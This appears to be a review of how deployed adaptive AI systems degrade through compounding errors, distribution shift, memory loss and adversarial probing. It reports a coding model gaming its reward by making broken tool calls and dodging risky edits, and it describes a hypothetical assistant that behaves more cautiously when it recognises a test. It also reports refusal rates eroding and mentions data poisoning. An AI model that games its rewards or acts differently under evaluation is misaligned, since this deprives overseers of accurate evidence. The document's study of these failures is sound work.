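# Error accumulation and adversarial probing in long-deployed adaptive systems

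## How a deployed system changes after release

An adaptive system is a deployed AI system whose behaviour changes with use. Spam and payment-fraud filters have long been adaptive because their operators retrain them on recent data. Language models are becoming adaptive as developers give them tools, notes that persist between sessions and, in a few cases, further training on what live users do. Over months of operation, such a system can fail in ways that a test lasting a few days will probably miss. Small errors build on each other, inputs arrive that nobody trained or tested for, and attackers have time to look for weaknesses. To estimate these risks, or to judge whether an operator has controlled them, one must first know which parts of the system change.

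### The parts and the routes

A company seldom releases a model alone. The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its response to an input. Around it there may be a memory, tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and a data pipeline that collects inputs and outcomes and prepares some of them for later training. For agents (language models that act in a series of steps, using tools and often a memory), Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the whole as θ = (M, mem, T, W): model, memory, tools and workflow, where the workflow is the arrangement of steps by which one or more agents do a job. After task number i the system has a record of what the agent did, τᵢ, and some feedback, rᵢ, and an update rule f produces the next version:

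θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Any of the four components may differ between one version and the next, so an operator's assurance that the model has not changed does little to show that the system is the same. Changes to tools, for example, can introduce security risks. In Shao and colleagues' laboratory tests, agents that wrote and reused tools produced potentially vulnerable ones in over 76% of cases, and agents that fetched tools from the internet failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

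The oldest way to change a deployed system is periodic retraining, in which the operator gathers recent data, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in. Updating the weights during live use shortens that cycle to hours, or in principle removes the delay entirely. Memory changes what the model reads before it answers, but not its weights. The last source of change is outside the system, when people or the environment respond to its outputs. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives the example of customers who learn to game a chatbot, and adds that agents modify the environments in which they work. When outputs affect later inputs or training data in this way, engineers call it a feedback loop.

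### Frozen, frozen with memory, learning in use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle of a large language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Users talk to a model with fixed weights, and telling it that it did well in a chat doesn't change those weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The developer may collect the feedback and train a successor, but that is a separate release. Outsiders mostly take this on trust, since developers disclose little about how often they update the model behind a product name.

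A frozen model with memory looks similar to one without it from the developer's side, but can behave quite differently for the user. Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, can carry information about a user across "days, weeks, months", according to a Meta executive quoted in The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). The Oxford Martin post treats memory as the easier case for safety, because an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is an advantage, but someone must first find the entry at fault. Shao and colleagues saw one coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fall from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated memory, with its weights unchanged.

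The best-documented cases of a model that learns in use come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The method needs feedback on the current version's behaviour, so Cursor releases a new checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) to users and collects data for the next training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than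 its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In each cycle, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the result against a suite of tests. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint, as often as every five hours. Because Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, Composer is an example of very fast retraining more than of a model that changes during a conversation. Research is moving towards models that do change during a conversation. S&P Global (2026) describes an Nvidia technique that updates a model's weights during use by training on the text the model is reading.

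*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported in December 2025 that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The Oxford Martin post said the same a month later, and no lab appears to have announced one since, as of autumn 2026. Cursor has published live-training results for Composer 1.5, but its models are specialised for coding. They are no longer far behind the most capable general-purpose models at that task. A later version, Composer 2.5, outscored Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings in a comparison of coding agents reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

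General-purpose models may never need weight updates to learn a job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh relays an argument from optimists about current training methods that a model can learn a job from its context (the text it can take in at once) if that context can hold six months of work. If they are right, most adaptation in future systems will happen through stored text, which an inspector who checks only the weights will not see.

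### An invented example: the fraud filter

In an invented example, a payment-fraud filter screens 100,000 payments a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are fraudulent. Its operator retrains the filter once a month. It takes the operator 45 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, roughly how long a customer might take to notice and dispute a strange charge.

The 45 days are the label delay, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. At any moment, about 4.5 million payments have no known outcome yet, and some 22,500 of those are frauds. When the filter is retrained, the newest payment with a known outcome is 45 days old. Just before the next retraining, a month later, all the filter's training examples are at least 75 days old. Between retrainings, the filter's weights are fixed and it has no memory like an agent's, but its accuracy can still change every day because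 the payments change.

### Kinds of shift

Let x be the data the filter receives about a payment (amount, merchant, place, time) and y be whether the payment is fraudulent or genuine. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y). Distribution shift means the payments in live use follow a different distribution, and statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution has changed.

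In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the probability of fraud given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a large furniture retailer signs up with the payment company, and the filter now receives many more payments of several thousand dollars. Payments of that size are no more likely to be fraudulent than before, but the filter was trained on few of them and may misclassify them. Some may be out-of-distribution inputs, of a kind absent or very rare in training.

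Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of features within each label, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, fraud may become more common while fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before. Suppose a data breach doubles the fraud rate from 0.5% to 1%, and a payment has features that are 100 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. Before the breach, the odds of fraud were 100 × 0.005/0.995, a probability of about 33%. Afterwards they are 100 × 0.01/0.99, a probability of about 50%. A filter that still outputs 33% underestimates the probability of fraud for every such payment, but the error is easy to correct by putting the new base rate into the calculation.

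Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A run of small charges at an unfamiliar merchant might once have meant a thief trying out stolen card numbers. Then the city's buses start to charge by the ride, and the same pattern is mostly commuters. No adjustment of the base rate repairs this, because the old lesson is false and the filter needs new labelled examples, which arrive 45 days late. (Label shift alters P(y | x) too, as the arithmetic above shows, so some authors draw the line elsewhere. The practical difference is whether correcting the base rate is enough.)

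In adversarial shift, somebody chooses the inputs to make the system fail. For example, a thief tries payments of different sizes, notices that those under $40 go through, and from then on steals $39 at a time. In the notation above, this may appear as a change in P(x), in P(y | x) or in both. Adversarial shift is distinct because it responds to the defence. Unlike furniture buyers, thieves change their habits when the operator retrains the filter.

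### How the sources of failure feed each other

Separate teams often handle the system's own errors, unfamiliar inputs and attackers, and a team that measures only the problem it handles will tend to underestimate that problem.

An error can put a system in a situation nobody tested. A coding agent that damages a file in step 10 starts step 11 in a broken project, though its testers may have tried it only on intact ones. Errors can also outlast the task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) traces how one flawed record of an agent's work could become a reusable skill, then generate training data, then influence several successor models. The survey describes this as an open problem and doesn't measure how often it happens. Cursor observed related problems in Composer. Training at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, which meant they carried no penalty, and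 the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and it began to edit less often. Cursor corrected the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring caught the second, which suggests that the tests before each release had missed it.

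Any error that a system makes consistently gives an attacker an opportunity. Adversarial probing means sending repeated queries to find inputs on which a system fails, and its value to the attacker grows with the number of consistent errors and how long they persist.

Unfamiliar inputs raise the error rate directly and make attacks harder to spot. In the weeks after the furniture retailer joins, the operator of the fraud filter expects odd payments and has few known outcomes to compare them with, so a thief who buys sofas stands out less. Attackers also create unfamiliar inputs themselves. If the system learns from what it receives, they can shape its later behaviour through poisoning, which means supplying data chosen to teach the system what the attacker wants. Transformer gives this as a reason to be glad that deployed weights are frozen, since bad actors could easily make a model racist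 if it updated on every piece of feedback.

### Why a test made before release expires

The results of a pre-release test apply to the deployed system because the developer ships the same model that evaluators examined. The Oxford Martin post argues that this stops being true when a system learns in use, because the model keeps changing and the test report describes a version that no longer exists. The post's examples are all hypothetical and concern CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months.

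In the first scenario, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than it was when evaluators measured that ability (capability drift). In the second, users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have honest purposes. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less. Neither scenario involves an attack. In the third, CodeBot learns to recognize the signs of a formal test and behaves more cautiously when it sees them, so repeating the original evaluation would no longer reveal the change.

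There is no documented case of a deployed frontier model losing its refusals by learning from users' objections, as happens in the story. The broader claim that ordinary training can weaken safety behaviour has better support. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on harmless data can weaken a model's safety mechanisms. Shao and colleagues let two models, each with 7 billion weights, train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems of their own making, and measured every 10 steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout. These models were small and no one checked their updates. CodeBot also learns without such checks. Cursor's cycle includes them, but how much they help depends on whether they test for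 lost refusals as well as for worse code.

The post says that an evaluation of a continually learning model has a "half-life". The term conveys that the evaluation becomes less valid as the model is used, but it also implies a steady, known rate of decay, which nobody has measured. The post probably also overstates how long tests of frozen models stay valid when it says they last until the next version. The results still hold for the test's own questions, but they can stop reflecting how well the system performs in service, as the fraud filter shows. *The AI Evaluability Gap* argues more generally that evidence decays when operating data change and users adapt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds refreshed data, new tools and changes in the surrounding software to the list of causes, each of which may undo a safety argument built on earlier tests.

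When a score changes, the operator needs to know whether the system changed or the world did. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes three measurements for medical devices that adapt: learning, the model's improvement on current data; potential, the shift in performance caused by the change of dataset; and retention, how much earlier knowledge survives each modification. For the fraud filter, the operator would at least need to keep last month's version and test set. If the old version also does worse on the new payments, the payments have become harder. If the new version does worse than the old one on the old payments, retraining has lost some of what the filter had learned.

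When a model learns from everything it meets, continuous testing becomes part of its training, and it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* adds that adaptive tests can find new failures, but no one can say what share they have found because the total is unknown. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, takes a more modest approach. It would give each approval an expiry date and a list of conditions that void it sooner, so operators wouldn't have to rerun every test all the time. It describes the scheme as proposed and the benefit of its monitoring plan as a hypothesis. The Oxford Martin post suggests, among other things, limiting how far a system may drift from its tested version, and concedes that none of its remedies is fully developed.

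Some legal rules also assume that a model stays fixed after training. Wilf-Townsend notes that provisions in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 identify models by the computing power used to train them, a proxy for ability that becomes less reliable if models gain abilities afterwards.

### The order of the work

Keeping an adaptive system reliable starts before release. The operator estimates how errors add up over a long run, tests any memory across many sessions, and traces how outputs return as inputs or training data. The operator also works out what a persistent attacker could achieve and protects the data the system will learn from. Once the system is running, the operator watches for inputs unlike those in training, measures accuracy even though the right answers come late, and looks for signs of probing in the logs. These findings help the operator decide when and how to retrain.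 Every update then needs its own check, with a way to stop the system or return it to an earlier version if the check fails.

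## Estimating how errors add up over a long run

How often a system fails over thousands of steps depends on how often it goes wrong at each step and on how an error affects later steps. The fraud filter scores each payment separately, so a wrong decision doesn't make the next one harder, at least until the filter's decisions reach its training data. An agent builds each step on earlier ones, so a single error can spoil everything that follows.

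### When one error ends the run

The simplest model assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that the system never corrects one. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon length, the number of steps the system completes without error at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

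For a success rate of 50%, the horizon length is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. People have drawn opposite lessons from this formula. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains per step also compound. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

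An operator who needs better than even odds of a clean run must accept a shorter run at the same error rate. For a 99% chance of a clean run, the system with p = 0.999 can take only 10 steps. A hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would need an error rate of at most about one in 43,000 steps to have at least even odds of an error-free month. To be 95% confident that its error rate was that low, testers would have to watch about 130,000 steps without seeing an error.

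### When the system can recover

Many errors are not fatal. A coding agent that edits the wrong file may notice when a test fails, and put the file back. Suppose that a system on the right track goes wrong at the next step with probability e, and that a system in error gets back on track with probability r. If qₜ is the chance that it is in error at step t, then

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ(1 − r) + (1 − qₜ)e

After enough steps, q settles at e/(e + r), the long-run share of time the system spends in error. With e = 1% and r = 20%, the share is 4.8%. If r drops to 2%, the share rises to 33%. Only the ratio of e to r matters, so doubling the recovery rate helps as much as halving the error rate.

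Counting errors can make the worse of these two systems look better. The system that recovers quickly makes about 9.5 new errors per 1,000 steps, while the slow one makes 6.7 because it is already in error a third of the time and can't start a new error during that time. An operator therefore needs to record how long errors last, which is 1/r steps on average (5 for the fast system and 50 for the slow one).

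Short tests also underestimate the slow system's error rate. The gap between q and its long-run value is multiplied by 1 − e − r at each step. With r = 20%, the gap is almost gone after a dozen steps, but with r = 2% it takes about a hundred. A test that stopped at step 20 would find the slow system in error 15% of the time, less than half the long-run value.

The model is too optimistic in one respect, because some errors can't be repaired. If one error in a hundred is permanent, such as deleting a database that has no backup, then at e = 1% the chance of a permanent error is about 1 in 10,000 per step. The formula for horizon length then gives a 50% chance of a permanent error within about 7,000 steps.

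### Why errors can grow faster than the run

The estimates so far use a fixed chance of error. That chance may jump after the first error, because the system then faces situations its training did not cover. The clearest analysis of this comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system trains on recorded demonstrations to predict what the expert did at each point. Developers do much the same when they fine-tune a language model on transcripts of a stronger model's work.

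Suppose the learner errs with average probability ε per step in the situations that the expert gets into. The run has T steps, and each wrong step costs one point. If the learner first goes wrong at step t, it enters a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets all the remaining steps wrong, at a cost of T − t + 1. If the risk is spread evenly over the run, the expected cost is at most

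ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

But ε is only an average over the T steps. If all the risk falls on the first step, the chance of going wrong there is Tε and the resulting loss is T, so the expected loss is T²ε. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. The table gives the expected loss for ε = 0.001.

| Steps in the run (T) | Each error costs one step (Tε) | Each error ruins the rest, risk spread evenly | Each error ruins the rest, risk at the start (T²ε) |
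|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the error rate on the expert's path is one in a thousand, the bound at 1,000 steps equals the length of the run, so it no longer rules out even a system that fails at every step.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer lets the learner act, with the expert taking some of the turns, and asks the expert for the right action in every situation that comes up. The developer adds those answers to the training data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle with the expert taking fewer turns each time. The learner gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes create, which is also an argument for retraining deployed systems on live cases.

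The bound improves because ε now measures errors on the learner's own path. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines μ as the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. The expected number of errors in T steps is Tε, so the expected loss is at most μTε. When μ = 1, a run of 100 steps at ε = 0.001 has an expected loss of at most 0.1 points. If the expert couldn't recover from one error, μ can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε, or 10 points. DAgger helps with mistakes that an expert could correct, but the learner still has to learn how to correct them.

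Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable even for plain cloning. The usual analysis counts wrong steps and multiplies them by the worst that each could cause. They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's action, and they analyse whole runs instead of single steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of

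R · log|Π| / n

where R is the most that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies (ways of acting) that the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrated runs. The length of the run doesn't appear. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with scores rescaled for length, longer runs did no worse.

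Their theorem requires that one of the learner's available policies match the expert exactly and that the learner use the same parameters at every step. Quadratic growth can return if the learner has separate parameters for each step or if the expert acts partly at random. The theorem also concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. An operator who knows only the per-step error rate on the expert's path still faces the T²ε bound, because Ross and Bagnell found a three-state task in which the worst case occurs. That is a good reason to test whole runs and record how many stay on course.

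DAgger outperformed competing training methods in a practical test with language-model agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in real software projects. A larger model acted as the expert and shared turns with the learner. On 466 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the DAgger-trained models solved 27.3% and 29.8%. Models trained to copy the expert's successful transcripts solved 22.9% and 23.4%, and the best competing method, which also trains on the learner's own path, reached 23.4% and 26.2%.

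Li and colleagues also measured drift directly. They let the 4-billion-parameter learner work on 100 tasks and compared its choices with the expert's in the situations it reached, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. For the cloned model, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 during training, then rose to 0.126. For the DAgger-trained model, it stayed near 0.10. So the mismatch the theory predicts does occur, and correcting it helps. But the gain over the best competitor at the smaller size is about 18 tasks, and nobody has shown that models many times larger would benefit as much.

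### When a model reads its own mistakes

Language models can also do worse after an error because their earlier outputs stay in the context, and training has taught them to continue text the way it began. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in the context make further errors more likely, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

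Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tried got the first step right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven they compared at this stage, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall to that level, so accuracy was clearly dropping during the run. The drop was not just due to old errors staying in the total, because a turn was marked correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before.

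The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the past answers are all correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from length, and any further decline as the share of errors rises must come from the errors. They found both effects. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so size had largely solved the problem of length, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and they report it in more realistic agent benchmarks too.

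"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The second explanation fits their finding that removing old turns from the context also helped non-thinking models. Asking non-thinking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

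Thinking also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could add at once with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without written reasoning failed beyond six. Developers have since replaced all four leading models, so these scores are a poor guide to the models in use in late 2026. The experimental method is still useful, because an operator can plant errors in an agent's transcript and compare its later accuracy with its accuracy after an error-free transcript to learn whether early errors lead to more.

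### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Self-conditioning would make an agent more likely to fail as a task goes on. For a while, data from more realistic tasks seemed to show the opposite. The data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks in software, security and machine learning and compares the results with how long people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026 the best horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

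Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet failed, its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is always the same. This is the pᵗ model with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

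People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate implies 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes.

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of getting through t minutes is

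S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

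The choice of curve matters a great deal away from the 50% mark. Under a constant hazard rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would achieve 99% success on tasks of up to 14 minutes, and it would complete a task of 160 hours, about a month of full-time human work, 0.1% of the time. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, it would achieve 99% success only on tasks of up to 50 seconds, but would complete the 160-hour task 6% of the time. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. Ord notes that it predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

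Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. In an invented example, half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes, the other half have one of 100 minutes, and the hazard rate is constant in both groups. When the groups are plotted together, the success rate falls by 28% as task length increases from 0 to 10 minutes, but by only 7% from 100 to 110 minutes. The agent appears to become less likely to fail as it goes on, but this is because it fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that, if tasks differ only in a fixed multiplier on their hazard rates, a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within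 each task, including a constant or rising hazard rate.

Running the same task more than once can distinguish these cases. Under a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. In general, the chance that two runs at length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) · t. For k = 2, two 30-minute successes are as likely as one at 42 minutes, and for k = 0.5, as one at 120 minutes. An evaluator can therefore plot success rates against task length for single runs and for pairs of runs, and estimate k by comparing the lengths at which the two curves reach the same success rate.

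Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. No model showed a statistically clear decline in its hazard rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the results for nine of the ten most capable models also pointed to a rising rate when Zhao included all the tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

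These estimates depend on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify. Runs of a task must be independent given its difficulty, long tasks must have the same spread of difficulty per minute as short ones, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not have distorted the comparison. The log-logistic curve must also describe single runs correctly. Conclusions about what happens inside a task require another assumption, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour, though it might instead be a harder kind of task from the start. The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation.

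The negative half of the argument is much stronger, since it requires only one set of constant rates that produces the same curve. The evidence for a rising hazard rate is suggestive at best. An operator who wants to know what share of a varied set of tasks an agent will complete can use METR's curve, within the range of lengths tested, whatever the cause of its shape. But deciding whether to leave an agent running on one job requires the hazard rate within that job. Zhao suggests measuring this by cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

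### How often agents recover, and what rewinding adds

Researchers have paid less attention to the recovery rate r than to the error rate. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured something close to it for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the transcripts, marked each wrong step and judged whether the agent later corrected it. About 84% of runs contained at least one error. The agent eventually corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected all of them in 14.2% of the runs with errors. On the harder benchmark, τ²-Bench, it corrected every error in only 3.4% of those runs.

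These numbers count a correction at any later point in the run, whereas r is a per-step rate. If an agent typically had ten steps left after an error, a total of 18.7% would correspond to an r of about 2%. The slow system in the earlier example had that rate and spent a third of its time in error. Larger models may well do better, but an operator shouldn't assume a figure like 20% without measuring it.

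Li and Cai then trained the model to recover from mistakes. They found points where attempts at the same task had diverged or where the agent had looped. They restarted the agent at those points with a hint and rewarded it if it did better than before. The overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4. Most of that gain probably came from making fewer mistakes, since the share of wrong steps that the agent corrected was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

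Another approach is to let the agent return to an earlier point in its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, and the software restores both the files and the context and adds a note on what went wrong. This differs from rollback, which returns the system itself to an earlier version. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The gain was small on the tasks that took the fewest steps and much larger on the others. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from another team, success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

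One of the tasks shows why returning to a checkpoint can work better than continuing after a mistake. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately malformed, without altering any. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued after the mistake made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. Another restarted from scratch 26 times, lost its finished repairs each time and never met all the requirements. The agent with checkpoints went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the job.

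Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each of them with and without rewinding. The agent recovered from 30% of the failures with rewinding and 8% without. Both parts of the saved state, the context and the files, matter. When the software restored only the context, success on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding, presumably because the context no longer included the agent's changes to the files. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%.

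The method works only on the agent's own files, so it cannot recall an email, reverse a payment or undo a change in another company's system. The agent also had more help than it would usually get at work, because an automatic checker reported the first unmet requirement each time it submitted a result. Without such a checker, an agent may not recognise that it should go back, and the low correction rates that Li and Cai found suggest that this could be common.

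### From one task to months of operation

Almost all of this evidence comes from single tasks with a clean start. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction that may contain many episodes or only part of one. A time horizon describes episodes. Months of operation may consist of thousands of episodes, and the important factor is then how much carries over from one to the next.

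If nothing carries over from one task to the next, failures add up. A hypothetical agent that does 50 tasks a day and succeeds at 98% of them will fail about once a day, or about 30 times a month. The chance of a month without a failure is practically zero, but that only matters to an operator who can't tolerate even one.

If failures leave lasting faults, such as a damaged file, a wrong entry in a customer database or a false note in the agent's memory, the recovery model applies again, with each step representing a day. Suppose each of those daily failures leaves one fault, and staff or the agent itself find and repair 5% of the outstanding faults each day. A five-day trial would end with four or five faults, but there would be about 16 after a month, and the number would eventually level off at 20. The operator can estimate both rates before release by planting known faults in a copy of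 the system and timing how long they last. Faults in the agent's memory need separate tests over many sessions, because the agent may act on them repeatedly before anyone notices.

One-task results are more useful for ruling a system out than for approving it. An agent that can't finish an eight-hour task in testing is unlikely to manage a similar month-long project unaided. Success at eight hours is much weaker evidence about the month-long project, because the curves' predictions differ so widely at that length and because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Ord notes that they all allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents and set few limits on resources. The results also apply to a particular combination of model and harness, the software that runs the model's tools, memory and retries. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better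 harness, so an operator who changes only the harness still needs to measure e and r again.

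## Testing an agent's memory over many sessions

An agent with frozen weights can still get worse as its memory changes. Suppose a user mentions a preference in January and in June asks for something that depends on it. The memory system must record the preference, keep it as later entries arrive, and retrieve it in June. The model must then use it correctly. If any of these stages fails, the user sees only a wrong answer and can't tell which stage caused it.

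### How one fact disappeared

In one simulated history, a user says in session 4 that they are loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence, and never mentions it again. The favourite brands of neighbours and colleagues come up in later sessions. Two memory systems lost the user's own preference in different ways.

In the first system, gpt-4o-mini edited a notebook after each session. It recorded VelvetEssence, the user's cosmetics brand, as a store. By session 12, the only note containing the word "cosmetics" was about a neighbour's favourite, MoonAura, and the agent named MoonAura as the user's brand even though the VelvetEssence note was still there. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in one update and kept five, none of which mentioned VelvetEssence. By session 40, the agent was naming a roommate's brand.

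In the second system, a newer model, gpt-6-luna, rewrote a running summary after each session within a word limit. At session 30 the summary still mentioned VelvetEssence, near the end, at word 1,164 of 1,255. Each of the next five rewrites exceeded the limit, so the software cut off the end of the text, and the summary no longer mentioned the brand.

### What AgingBench measures

Both cases come from AgingBench, a benchmark first released in May 2026 and since extended to newer models. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program generates each history, or timeline, by planting statements in ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant. A timeline has 50 to 200 sessions. The six scenarios cover research, everyday life, project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email.

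The main experiments use 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens of text. The user states every fact within the first eight sessions, and each fact has 12 rivals, which are other people's values for the same thing. Some details, such as the user's coworking space, go through 24 versions. At ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, the benchmark freezes the memory and tests the agent on single facts, current values, counts, and questions that require linking several statements. The program planted the statements, so it has the right answer at each checkpoint and can score replies by rule, without a second model as judge.

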